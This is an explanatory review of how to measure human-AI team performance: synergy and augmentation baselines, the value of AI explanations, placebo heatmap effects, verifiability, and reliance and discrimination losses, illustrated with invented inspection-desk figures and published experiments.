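At the inspection desk, the inspector's error rate is 12.0% and the AI's is 6.4%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 8 parts in 1,000. They are both wrong on 20, so the correlation between their errors is about 0.15. If the inspector also misjudged all 64 parts that the AI got wrong, the correlation would be about 0.71, and the highest accuracy possible from choosing between their answers would drop to 93.6%, the same as the AI's alone.

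Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that a pair can be unable to outperform its better party even when the ceiling is higher. Reaching the ceiling requires knowing who is right, but in practice a pair has only the two answers and each party's confidence. Under the paper's statistical model, as the errors become more alike, neither party has much evidence in a growing share of the remaining disagreements. Above a certain correlation between the errors, no rule that combines the answers and the confidence can outperform the better party.

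The paper's simple formula puts this threshold at roughly the parties' accuracy, but it is exact only when both score close to 50%. An evaluator therefore shouldn't use it to rule out synergy in practice, even though the paper illustrates it with two radiologists who are right 75% of the time. The proof also leaves out discussions in which the parties reach an answer that neither had at first. An AI that makes different mistakes from the inspectors may help them more than a slightly more accurate one that fails on the same parts as they do.

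Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes making the ceiling the benchmark a pair has to beat. Ferrario argues that the usual definition compares averages, so a pair can beat both the person's average and the AI's average while doing worse than the better available answer on individual cases. Ferrario considers the stricter benchmark useful where each error matters, as in diagnosis or court decisions, and accepts the usual one for routine work in which a firm would otherwise run a single system.

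Ferrario also proves that a pair can never beat this benchmark by choosing between the two answers. A pair can do better with numerical estimates, because the errors can cancel out when the estimates are averaged. If a part is 100 mm long and the inspector estimates 98 mm and the AI 103 mm, their average is 100.5 mm, which is closer than either estimate.

For yes-or-no decisions, however, the ceiling is a poor pass mark, because all seven pairs of doctors and AI fell short of it, including the three that did better than either member alone. It is more useful for measuring how much is left to gain. If the ceiling is barely above the stronger party, better explanations or training in how to use the AI won't help much, and the firm needs a different AI. If it is far above, the problem is how people settle disagreements with the AI.

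### An experiment in which the pair won

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested people and AI together on a task in which people knew things that the algorithm didn't. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game in which they managed a shop's stock, deciding in each period how many items to order to meet demand without paying to store too much. Each participant played three games based on real products, one in each of three conditions. A standard ordering algorithm made a recommendation in every condition. Scores are profits on a common scale.

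| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, using the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person, using the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Person, using the algorithm's and the language model's recommendations | 0.534 |
| Language model, with advice from the person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning before deciding for themselves earned about 10% more than the better of the person and the language model working alone, a statistically significant difference. When the language model decided and the person only gave occasional advice, the pair did no better than the language model alone. Whether a person and an AI show synergy can therefore depend on how they divide the work.

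The researchers recorded where people's orders differed from the AI's recommendations. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock on its way. The language model sometimes failed to detect this, and people ordered more to make up for it. In a game about blazers, people ordered less than the AI recommended in summer and more towards autumn.

An average gain like this doesn't prove that anyone working with the AI outperformed both the AI and their own score alone. Suppose an AI scores 0.48, and half the people score 0.40 alone and the other half 0.56, so their average is also 0.48. With the AI, the weaker half copy it and score 0.48, while the stronger half ignore it and still score 0.56. The average rises to 0.52, above both the AI's score and the people's average alone, although each person has only matched the better of their own score and the AI's.

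Baek and colleagues could not directly measure how many people scored higher with the AI than either they or the AI would have alone, because a person can't play the same game afresh twice. Instead, they gave each person who worked without the AI the better of their own score and the AI's, and compared the spread of these figures with the spread of scores among people who used the AI. Suppose 80% of the first group's figures fall at or below some level, but only 40% of the people who used the AI score that low. Then at least 40% of people must have gained from working with the AI, because copying or ignoring it cannot account for the difference. This minimum was 60%, 30% and 36% for the three games.

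These minimums are uncertain, with one confidence interval from 12% to 58%. The average gain per individual, measured against the better of their own score and the AI's, was clearly positive in only one game, close to zero in another and uncertain in the third. The participants were not professional stock managers. The person "alone" already had the algorithm's help, which is a fair baseline for a company that already uses such an algorithm, but the experiment doesn't show how people would do without one.

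### Which baseline to use

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer synergy as the test because most people assume a combined system should beat both of its parts, and if it doesn't, they could just use the better part. They conclude that, on the measures researchers studied, using either the people alone or the AI alone would have been better on average. They accept augmentation as the measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where an AI's goals conflict with human values.

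Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that early work on complementarity had in mind settings where a person, such as a doctor or forensic expert, remains accountable for the decision. That work still compared the pair with the AI alone, even though it had ruled out using the AI alone. Someone who considers the doctor indispensable can fairly object that a hospital cannot act on a negative synergy score.

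The disagreement largely disappears if the baseline is an option the firm could choose. Synergy is the right test if an AI could legally and safely inspect parts by itself. If the law requires an inspector, the firm can only choose among the inspector alone, other AI systems and other ways of working with them, so augmentation is the right test. Synergy is still worth reporting, because a negative score shows how much accuracy the firm loses by having a person decide. That loss may be worth accepting if the person's job is to stop rare disasters that won't appear in a test of 1,000 ordinary parts.

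The AI's score must also come from conditions it would face in real use. The models that Bean and colleagues tested scored high alone, but this depended on a full description of each case, which a patient at home would have had to write. A pair that scores lower than that may still have done as well as any available alternative. Some tasks have no baseline for either party working alone, because neither can do them alone, and the 2024 meta-analysis left these out.

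When *H* and *A* are close, taking the larger of the two creates a small bias. Suppose the inspector and the AI each have a true accuracy of 90%. In any one test, chance will push one score above the other, so the larger score will average slightly more than 90%, and the pair will look slightly worse than it is. A larger test reduces the bias. An evaluator who already knows which party is stronger can name that party as the baseline in the plan.

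### Complementarity as a yes-or-no property

Many researchers record complementarity as a yes or a no, depending on whether the pair made fewer errors than either member alone. Ferrario and colleagues object that this property is purely relative. Two incompetent parties qualify if they make slightly fewer errors together. A person working with a perfect AI can never qualify, even if the pair makes no errors, because it can't make fewer than the AI. An overall yes can also hide a group of cases on which the pair does worse than the AI, such as the parts from one supplier.

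They also object that researchers can establish complementarity only afterwards, when they know the right answers, so it doesn't help an inspector decide whom to believe about the part on the table. An update to the AI or a change in the inspectors' habits can end complementarity too. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as training, monitoring and tests on the kind of case it is meant for.

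A yes also says nothing about the size or the cost of the gain. The 0.4 points of synergy at the inspection desk count as complementarity, but they could easily be chance. With 24 good overrides and 20 bad ones, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.7, even if the 1,000 judgements are independent. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the cost of the collaboration from the gain:

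Net gain = (min(*e*₁, *e*₂) − *e*₃) − *λc*

Here *e*₃ is the pair's error rate, min(*e*₁, *e*₂) is the lower of the two error rates when each works alone, *c* is the cost of working together, and *λ* is the number of points of accuracy that would justify one unit of cost. Adding the inspector to the explained AI takes 26 seconds per part, or more than seven hours on 1,000 parts, and yields four more correct decisions. The net gain is positive only if the firm would pay for about 108 minutes of an inspector's time to get one more decision right. Each firm has to choose its own *λ*, so two firms with identical test results can reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

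Their example is an imagined forensic laboratory that compares voices on recordings. An examiner and a speaker-recognition program usually agree, and together they are only slightly more accurate than the better of the two alone. Each extra round of checking takes scarce expert time and needs documentation that will hold up under cross-examination, so pursuing small gains in accuracy delays investigations and hearings. The laboratory accepts small gains that take little extra work but doesn't seek them out.

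Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because firms would then focus on passing a relative yes-or-no test and neglect the reliability of the whole process. They ask evaluators to report how large the gain is, how stable it is over time and what resources it takes to sustain.

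## Measuring what the explanation adds

Augmentation and synergy include the effects of both the AI's answers and its explanations. The value of the explanation is the score with the explained version minus the score with the unexplained one. This difference isolates the effect of the explanations only if the evaluator assigns people to the versions at random and both versions give the same answers.

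At the invented inspection desk, the inspectors being compared use different models, so the 1.0-point gain combines the effect of the explanations with the effect of changing the model. Suppose the desk adds a group that sees the changed model's answers without the explanations, and this group judges 92.7% of parts correctly. Inspectors who also see the explanations score 94.0%, so the explanations add 1.3 points. Inspectors with the original model score 93.0%, so the change to the model lowers accuracy by 0.3 points.

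### Three values of an explanation

A gain of 1.3 points is hard to judge by itself. The explanations may be poor, or the inspectors may already have been so good that no explanation could have helped much. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) compares the gain with two limits that the evaluator can estimate before anyone sees an explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman imagine an ideal user who knows how often each piece of information occurs with each outcome and always takes the action with the highest expected score.

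| Value | Calculation | Invented desk |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | Ideal user who sees each case, minus the best score from treating every case alike | 97.0 − 90.0 = 7.0 points |
| Human-complementary | Ideal user who sees each case, minus ideal user who sees only the decisions people made without explanations | 97.0 − 92.7 = 4.3 points |
| Behavioural | People with explanations, minus people without | 94.0 − 92.7 = 1.3 points |

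An inspector who passed every part without looking would be right about the 900 sound ones, which gives the 90.0%. The 97.0% is an assumption. The inspectors had 4.3 points left to gain, and the explanations added 1.3 of them, or 30%.

The ideal user doesn't always follow people's decisions. The inspector working alone flags 160 parts, of which only 70 are defective, so an ideal user who saw only those flags would pass every part and score 90.0%, compared with the inspector's 88.0%. By this scoring rule, the desk would do better with no inspection at all. That is absurd if the parts are aircraft brakes, so the firm needs a rule that penalises a missed defect more than a false alarm. If the firm can't agree on the penalty, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of scoring rules and reporting the lowest value.

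In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends checking two values before running an experiment. If the theoretic value is small, looking at individual cases hardly helps anyone, and the evaluator needs a different task. If the human-complementary value is small, people already use most of the information. The experiment is worth running only when both values are large. If people in the experiment still fall well short of the ideal user, the developers can redesign the explanation or train people to use it.

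An ideal user who could look up each photograph in the data would know every answer and score 100%, because every photograph is different. Guo and colleagues avoid this by sorting similar cases into groups and telling the ideal user only which group a case belongs to. They choose the grouping that gives the highest score, provided that the score on new cases is almost as high as on the cases used to create the grouping. The limit therefore depends on how the cases are grouped.

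The limit may also be too low if people know things that the dataset leaves out. To check, the evaluator can add people's own decisions to the case information that the ideal user receives. If the ideal user's score rises, the decisions contain extra knowledge, and the higher score becomes the limit.

Guo and colleagues tried the method on hospital data, where the decision was whether to perform an invasive test for heart disease. The theoretic value was about a quarter of the score available without looking at the patient. They then asked how well an ideal user would do with only an explanation and no X-ray. Showing a similar earlier patient was more informative than SHAP or LIME, but every explanation was much less informative than the X-ray. They warn that this ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice.

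### Why an ideal user learns nothing from an explanation

Call the input *x*, the AI's output *ŷ* and the explanation *z*. Methods such as SHAP and LIME calculate the explanation from the other two, so *z* = *E*(*x*, *ŷ*). Let *R* be the best average score a user can reach with the information in brackets. Guo and colleagues prove that:

*R*(*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *R*(*x*, *ŷ*)

The AI's input and output together determine the explanation. An ideal user who has both therefore already knows the explanation, and seeing it can't change their estimate of the probability that a part is defective. For the same reason, the AI's output can't help an ideal user who has all of the AI's inputs.

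The proof assumes that the user sees everything the AI sees. If the AI weighs each part but the inspector's screen doesn't show the weight, an explanation that mentions the weight gives the inspector new information.

Otherwise, an explanation can help only because people are not ideal users. Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of limited user. Some people extract too little from the case, such as an inspector who overlooks a hairline crack until the explanation highlights it. Others have the information they need but choose badly, perhaps because they are tired or rushed. An explanation can help them estimate whether the AI is right, for example by showing that it relied on a feature they also consider important. The third kind knows nothing about the task or the AI, and so cannot judge whether a reason is good. This person benefits only if the explanation gives direct information about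 the answer, such as the probability that the AI is correct.

The value of an explanation therefore depends on who receives it. Highlighting the same crack could raise a new inspector's score by several points and do nothing for one who would have spotted it anyway.

### Hotel reviews and random highlights

Guo and colleagues re-analysed two earlier experiments to show how the three values work. One of them, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), had online workers tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was right on 87% of the reviews, which made it more accurate than the AI in the hotel-review experiment described earlier. Each condition had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews.

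| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The prediction and a heatmap of the ten words with most weight in the model | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Another group saw the AI's prediction with a random heatmap, which highlighted the same number of words as the real one but at random. Their screen was otherwise identical to that of the people with real heatmaps. The random heatmap was therefore a proper placebo, and its effect should be measured against the group that saw only the prediction.

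Guo and colleagues report that real heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over the prediction alone (95% interval 7 to 13), similar reviews by 8 (4 to 11) and random heatmaps by 7 (3 to 10). Highlighting words at random produced about two-thirds of the gain from highlighting the words that mattered. The content of the explanation accounts for the remaining three points or so, and that difference is uncertain because the intervals overlap.

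The likely reason is that both kinds of heatmap made people follow the AI more often. Lai and Tan report that people followed 78.7% of its predictions with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones, a significant difference. If people followed the AI at those rates without knowing when it was right, their accuracy would be 0.87 × 78.7% + 0.13 × 21.3% = 71.2% with real heatmaps and 67.3% with random ones. The actual scores were 72.5% and about 69%, so following the AI this way could explain almost all of the result.

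Blindly following the AI helps only when it is usually right. If it had been right on only 40% of the reviews, following it more often would have lowered accuracy.

Stating the AI's accuracy had a similar effect. Lai and Tan falsely told other participants that the AI was only 50% accurate, and these participants still did significantly better than people who saw the prediction with no statement. The advantage disappeared when the statement added that 50% meant 5 correct answers out of 10. It seems almost any extra detail beside a prediction can make people trust it, unless they understand that the detail is a warning.

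The heatmap results also show that an explanation can help people even when the human-AI pair has no synergy. People who saw real heatmaps scored 10.6 points higher than people who saw only the prediction, but 14.5 points lower than the AI.

Guo and colleagues' limits help explain why there was so much to gain. Without explanations, people's decisions gave an ideal user only about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing. By Guo and colleagues' rough figures, this left about 40 points to gain, and real heatmaps added about ten. However, the limits can't predict actual gains, since a random heatmap added seven points despite containing no information about the review.

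Guo and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The baseline group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Adding any of four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. The only change whose interval excluded zero was a 0.02 drop on beer reviews when people saw highlights for both possible answers. People can already tell whether a reviewer liked a beer, and the explanations added almost no information beyond what was in their own decisions. Guo and colleagues say their procedure would have predicted this failure before the study, but they made that claim after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested by predicting a study's results in advance.

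Guo and colleagues also tried the method on simulated users, who had to judge whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations listed the model's internal features that mattered most on each text. An ideal user gained almost nothing from seeing more than three features, but the simulated users' gain rose from 0.02 with three features to 0.04 with five, so they were evidently not using all the information in the first three. A language model played the users, and simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, so the result illustrates the method but is weak evidence about people.

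### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Most of these participants were online workers with no special knowledge. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested explanations on people doing their own jobs. In a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In an online experiment, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. The researchers preregistered both experiments.

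Every participant saw the AI's score, from 0 to 100, and was told that a score below 90 suggested a problem. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the areas that had led to the score. Both groups saw the same scores, so only the heatmaps could have caused a difference beyond chance. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective cases judged correctly and the share of sound cases judged correctly.

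| | Workers, no heatmap | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, no heatmap | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.01 | 4.88 | 10.71 | 10.29 |

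The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 points in the factory and 4.7 points in radiology. The 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, are about 3 to 12 points and about 1 to 8, respectively. Participants with heatmaps were slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment.

The average worker without heatmaps missed five of the 28 defects and rejected about eight sound boards, while the average worker with them missed two defects and rejected fewer than one sound board. Among radiologists, the heatmaps reduced false alarms from about 14 to 10 of the 43 clear X-rays but made no difference to the number of lesions found.

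These results are much better than those for the sentiment task, but they don't rule out a placebo effect, because neither experiment had a group with random heatmaps. The factory data give some evidence that the heatmaps' content mattered. Workers with heatmaps followed the AI more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, which would not happen if they were following it blindly. The radiologists' results look more like those of the hotel-review experiment, because radiologists with heatmaps followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. This raised their score because the AI was usually right.

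Both experiments provide little evidence on wrong outputs, because the published percentages imply that the AI made only five mistakes on the circuit boards and five on the X-rays. The radiologists' rates of 57.7% and 50.8% therefore correspond to an average of 2.9 and 2.5 mistakes caught per person, on the same five images. A different set of five images could easily give a different result.

Senoner and colleagues also compared people with the AI working alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the boards and 82.2% on the X-rays. In both tasks the average person with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI, and 73.1% of the workers with heatmaps beat it. But on the X-rays the result depends on the measure. The AI was right on 45 of the 50 images (90%), while radiologists with heatmaps were right on 79%. The radiologists do better on balanced accuracy because it gives the seven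 images with lesions as much weight as the 43 clear ones, and the AI missed two of the seven. A hospital would have to decide which weighting matches the harm from a missed lesion. Neither experiment included people working without AI, so augmentation and synergy can't be measured from the results.

Senoner and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jabbour and others that found a smaller gain, with explanations raising accuracy by 1.5 points over the same kind of AI without them. Participants also saw deliberately biased explanations, which Senoner and colleagues suggest may have reduced their trust in the sound ones. The smaller gain may instead be closer to what explanations would add on a less suitable task.

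### Whether people must be able to check the answer

Studies using circuit boards, hotel reviews and beer reviews found very different results. To explain why, Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people do better than either they or the AI would alone only to the extent that the explanations let them verify the AI's answer.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI says there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path could take a person a long time, but checking one takes seconds. The person can accept every answer with a valid path and spend their effort on the rest, so the pair can do better than either alone even if the AI is less accurate than the person. But a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. They also predict that small changes to the task would remove the benefit. For example, if the question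 is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit doesn't verify the answer, but the shortest paths to all three would.

The same type of explanation, such as highlighted words, can help more in one task than in another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader doesn't need to read further. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because it may say that the film was terrible, which would make the answer wrong even though the reason was plausible. A bad reason can also lead people to reject a correct answer. Even if they don't reject it, they have to solve the problem from the beginning and save no time.

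Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that the explanations did so in five tasks, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tasks. In those three, people who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence also achieved this, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves and had no independent measure of how easily people could check each answer.

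The claim is about synergy, which is a stricter test than whether the explanation improves people's performance. The 10-point gain from heatmaps in hotel reviews doesn't contradict it, because people with heatmaps still did far worse than the AI.

Guo and colleagues reply that verification matters when the explanation itself reveals the answer, but that an explanation can also help people make better use of what they already know. For example, a note that the AI is unreliable on parts from a new supplier doesn't verify the answer for any particular part, but it may prompt an inspector to look at those parts more carefully and rely on what they know about the supplier. On this view, Fok and Weld overlook the connections among the explanation, the AI's answer and the details of the case, which people can learn to use.

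The factory result is compatible with both positions. A heatmap highlights a component on the circuit board, and the worker can compare it with a picture of a faultless board, which every participant had on screen. This comes close to verifying the AI's answer. It may also explain why online workers without factory experience gained almost as much from the heatmaps (6.3 points) when Senoner and colleagues repeated the test with them. A board with no highlighted area is harder to check, because the AI may have missed a defect, so verification is one-sided here, as in the maze.

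Before running the full experiment, an evaluator can test how easily people can verify the AI's answers. A small group marks each answer as right or wrong, with explanations shown for only some of the answers. If the explanations don't make these judgements faster or more accurate, Fok and Weld's theory predicts no synergy from them. A gain in the full experiment would then be evidence for Guo and colleagues' broader view, unless a placebo produced the same gain.

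### What the meta-analyses found about explanations

The value of an explanation depends heavily on the task, so an average over many tasks will combine large gains with small losses. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which roughly half of the results came from systems that gave explanations, found no significant effect of explanations. Their 2026 update found that explanations were associated with greater augmentation. Explanations may have improved, since the generative AI in the update can write its reasons in ordinary sentences, or the tasks may have changed.

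The 2026 result may also be partly due to the AI's answers, because augmentation includes their effect. In Lai and Tan's experiment, augmentation with real heatmaps was 21.4 points, and the AI's prediction alone accounted for 10.8 of those points. If the experiments with explanations also used better AI systems, their augmentation would be greater even if the explanations had no effect.

Both findings also come from comparing experiments that weren't randomly assigned to include explanations. Researchers may add explanations when a task is hard, or when they expect people to distrust the AI. Other features of the studies matter too, such as whether participants learned the right answers. A better synthesis would include only experiments that randomly assigned people to use the same AI with or without explanations, calculate the difference within each, and average those differences. It could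 also report placebo comparisons separately where they exist.

The association in the 2026 update gives a firm reason to test a version with explanations, but the firm can't use it to estimate how much of the gain, if any, to expect from the explanations.

### Why predictions and ratings can't replace the task

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compares real decisions with two common substitutes for them: predicting the AI's output and rating the system.

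Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. In the proxy task, they learned how much fat each meal contained and predicted whether the AI would classify the fat content as above a certain percentage. In the real task, they judged this themselves, with the AI's recommendation to help them. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Each participant saw two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised.

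People who did the proxy task trusted and preferred the similar meals. People who did the real task trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they were better at spotting the AI's errors when they saw the similar meals. A developer who relied on ratings from the real task would therefore have chosen the explanation that made errors harder to spot.

Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because predicting the AI's output forces people to study its reasons. In real work they can ignore the reasons, and often do, because people tend to avoid mental effort even on important decisions. A good score on the proxy task shows that someone can understand the explanation when they have to, but not that they will use it when their attention is on the meal, or that understanding the AI helps them judge fat content.

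Another problem with ratings is that people are poor judges of their own performance. In Lai and Tan's experiment, only about 42% of participants correctly estimated how many reviews they got right, while 40% guessed too low and 18% too high. Ratings are also easy to manipulate and can favor misleading explanations. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when its explanations hid the bias as when they revealed it.

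Observing people closely can change how they perform. In a third study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants worked in person and thought aloud. The study helped explain why people preferred one kind of explanation, but talking through their decisions may have made them think harder than they otherwise would. Evaluators can use such sessions to find confusing wording or heatmaps that people misread, but they should measure performance with people who work in silence.

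## Testing what people do when the AI is wrong

A test on the real task gives an average score over cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. People can make errors by changing the AI's correct answers or by failing to correct its wrong ones. Two systems can have nearly the same average even if people miss far more of the AI's mistakes with one than with the other, so the evaluator should score the two kinds of cases separately.

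### Keeping correct outputs and correcting wrong ones

The keep rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the person leaves correct. The correction rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the person corrects.

| Invented figures | Inspector with unexplained AI | Inspector with explained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs kept | 918 of 940 (97.7%) | 916 of 936 (97.9%) |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 24 of 64 (37.5%) |
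| Parts judged correctly | 93.0% | 94.0% |

The two inspectors' overall scores differ by one point, but the one with explanations corrects wrong outputs almost twice as often. The overall score hides this because it weights each rate by how often the situation arises:

Joint score = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *k* the keep rate and *c* the correction rate. With the explained AI, the correction rate has a weight of only 6.4% in the score. Suppose the factory changes suppliers and the AI's accuracy on the new parts falls to 80%, but the keep and correction rates stay the same. The inspector would then score 85.8% with the explained AI and 82.1% with the unexplained one, a difference of 3.7 points. Both scores are below the 88.0% that the inspector achieved alone on the old parts.

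The correction rate doesn't show how the person would have judged the same cases without the AI. Working alone, the inspector gets 44 of those 64 parts right, so following the explained AI turns 20 correct judgements into errors.

Each rate can also combine errors with different consequences. Suppose the inspector with explanations catches 10 of the 17 defects that the AI misses, but clears only 14 of the 47 sound parts that it wrongly flags. The inspector then corrects 59% of the misses and 30% of the false alarms, so the combined rate of 37.5% is of little use to a firm that cares mainly about misses.

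### Why the share of advice followed is a poor measure

Many studies report how often people follow the AI's advice. At the invented desk, the inspector accepts 96.6% of outputs from the AI without explanations and 95.6% from the AI with explanations, so the two versions look almost the same on this measure. An inspector who rejected 44 of the explained AI's outputs at random would also accept 95.6% of them, but would judge only about 89.8% of the parts correctly.

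The share also includes cases where the AI made no difference. The inspector and the explained AI independently reach the same answer on 856 of the 1,000 parts, so an inspector who never looked at the AI's advice would still appear to follow most of it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by counting only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. It defines the reliance level as the probability that the final decision matches the AI's answer in those cases. The inspector and the explained AI disagree on 144 parts, and the inspector switches to the AI's answer on 100 of them, so the reliance level is 69%. The need to identify these disagreements is another reason to record people's own answers before they see the AI's.

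The usual definition of appropriate reliance, following correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, can also lead to contradictory conclusions. The inspector with the unexplained AI makes 70 errors, 48 by accepting wrong outputs and 22 by rejecting correct ones, so the inspector seems to trust the AI too much. But the AI alone judges 94.0% of the parts correctly and the inspector with the AI only 93.0%, so the inspector would do better by always accepting the AI's outputs. Guo and colleagues point out the same contradiction in published experiments.

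They also object that the definition counts every mistake equally. Following the AI to a wrong answer is a serious misjudgement if the person was much more likely than the AI to be right, but hardly matters if the two were about equally likely to be right.

### Trusting too much and trusting in the wrong places

Guo and colleagues therefore measure mistakes by how much they lower the score. They again use an ideal user, but this one can only choose between the person's answer and the AI's, knowing how often each is right on each type of case. This user doesn't know the truth about any individual case, so the ideal score is usually lower than the ceiling, which assumes that the pair always follows whichever of them is right.

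Suppose 80 of the 144 disagreements at the desk are about scratches and 64 are about stains. The AI is right about 76 of the scratches and 24 of the stains, and the inspector is right about the rest. The ideal user follows the AI on scratches and the inspector on stains, which settles 76 + 40 = 116 disagreements correctly. Adding the 836 parts on which both are right gives 952 correct decisions.

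The ideal user makes mistakes too. On four of the 80 scratches, the inspector was right and the AI was wrong, so the usual definition would count following the AI on those four as trusting it too much. But following the AI on every scratch is still the best policy for someone who can't tell those four from the others.

The ideal user follows the AI in only 80 disagreements, whereas the inspector follows it in 100. Someone who followed it 100 times would do best by following it on all 80 scratches and any 20 stains. On average, they would judge 76 scratches, 7.5 of those 20 stains and 27.5 of the other 44 stains correctly, bringing the total to 947 correct parts.

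| Invented figures | Parts judged correctly, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Explained AI alone, the better of the two parties | 936 |
| Inspector with the explained AI | 940 |
| Ideal user who follows the AI as often as the inspector does | 947 |
| Ideal user | 952 |

The ideal user gains 16 parts over the AI alone, and Guo and colleagues express the inspector's losses as shares of that possible gain:

- Reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely: (952 − 947) / 16 = 31%
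- Discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong cases: (947 − 940) / 16 = 44%

The inspector achieves the remaining 25%. Telling the inspector to trust the AI less could recover at most five parts, while telling them that the AI judges stains poorly could recover all 12.

Guo and colleagues used the same calculation to reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI than either did alone, but adding explanations didn't help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people trust the AI too much, since people with explanations did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would, but that this reduced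 their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. They suggest designing explanations that help people recognise the cases where the AI is likely to fail, instead of trying to raise or lower trust in general.

Guo and colleagues calculated the ideal user's score without first grouping similar cases, which exaggerates what people could have achieved. They report that their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with grouped cases.

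In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal user gained little from also having the person's answer, so the experiment couldn't have shown much synergy, however well people used the AI. Participants who were shown the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw heatmaps, and Guo and colleagues think the accuracy figure helped them tell when to follow the AI. It is hard to explain how, because everyone in that group saw the same figure beside every review.

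The effect of AI help can also depend on the type of answer people give. In a third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people estimated the probability that a defendant would be rearrested and gave a yes-or-no prediction. People with the AI's help gave better probabilities than people working alone, but their yes-or-no predictions were about the same. An evaluator should therefore measure reliance using the type of answer that the job requires.

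### Scoring the pair as the AI gets worse

These calculations use whatever mistakes the AI happened to make during the test. An accurate AI makes few, so an evaluator who wants to know how people handle its mistakes has to include some deliberately.

Joint activity testing, developed at Ohio State University since 2020, is a method for testing what people do when the AI is wrong. Morey and Rayo describe it in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* as measuring how well people and a machine perform together as the challenge increases. It produces a curve instead of a single score, and is meant to anticipate how the people and machine would respond to situations the test didn't include.

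Morey, Rayo and Woods, who had argued in 1985 that the person and the machine should count as one system, used the method to study AI predictions in hospitals. In the study, which they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed the records of ten past intensive-care patients. They rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. The better they were, the higher they rated patients who were heading for an emergency and the lower they rated the others. There were four conditions:

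- no AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's record
- both the prediction and the annotations

In every condition, participants also saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Suppose the score is how much higher people rate their worry about emergencies than about other patients, on average, and that it is three points without AI. A 60% improvement would raise it to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would reduce it to zero, and a 120% loss would mean that people were more worried about the patients who were not in danger.

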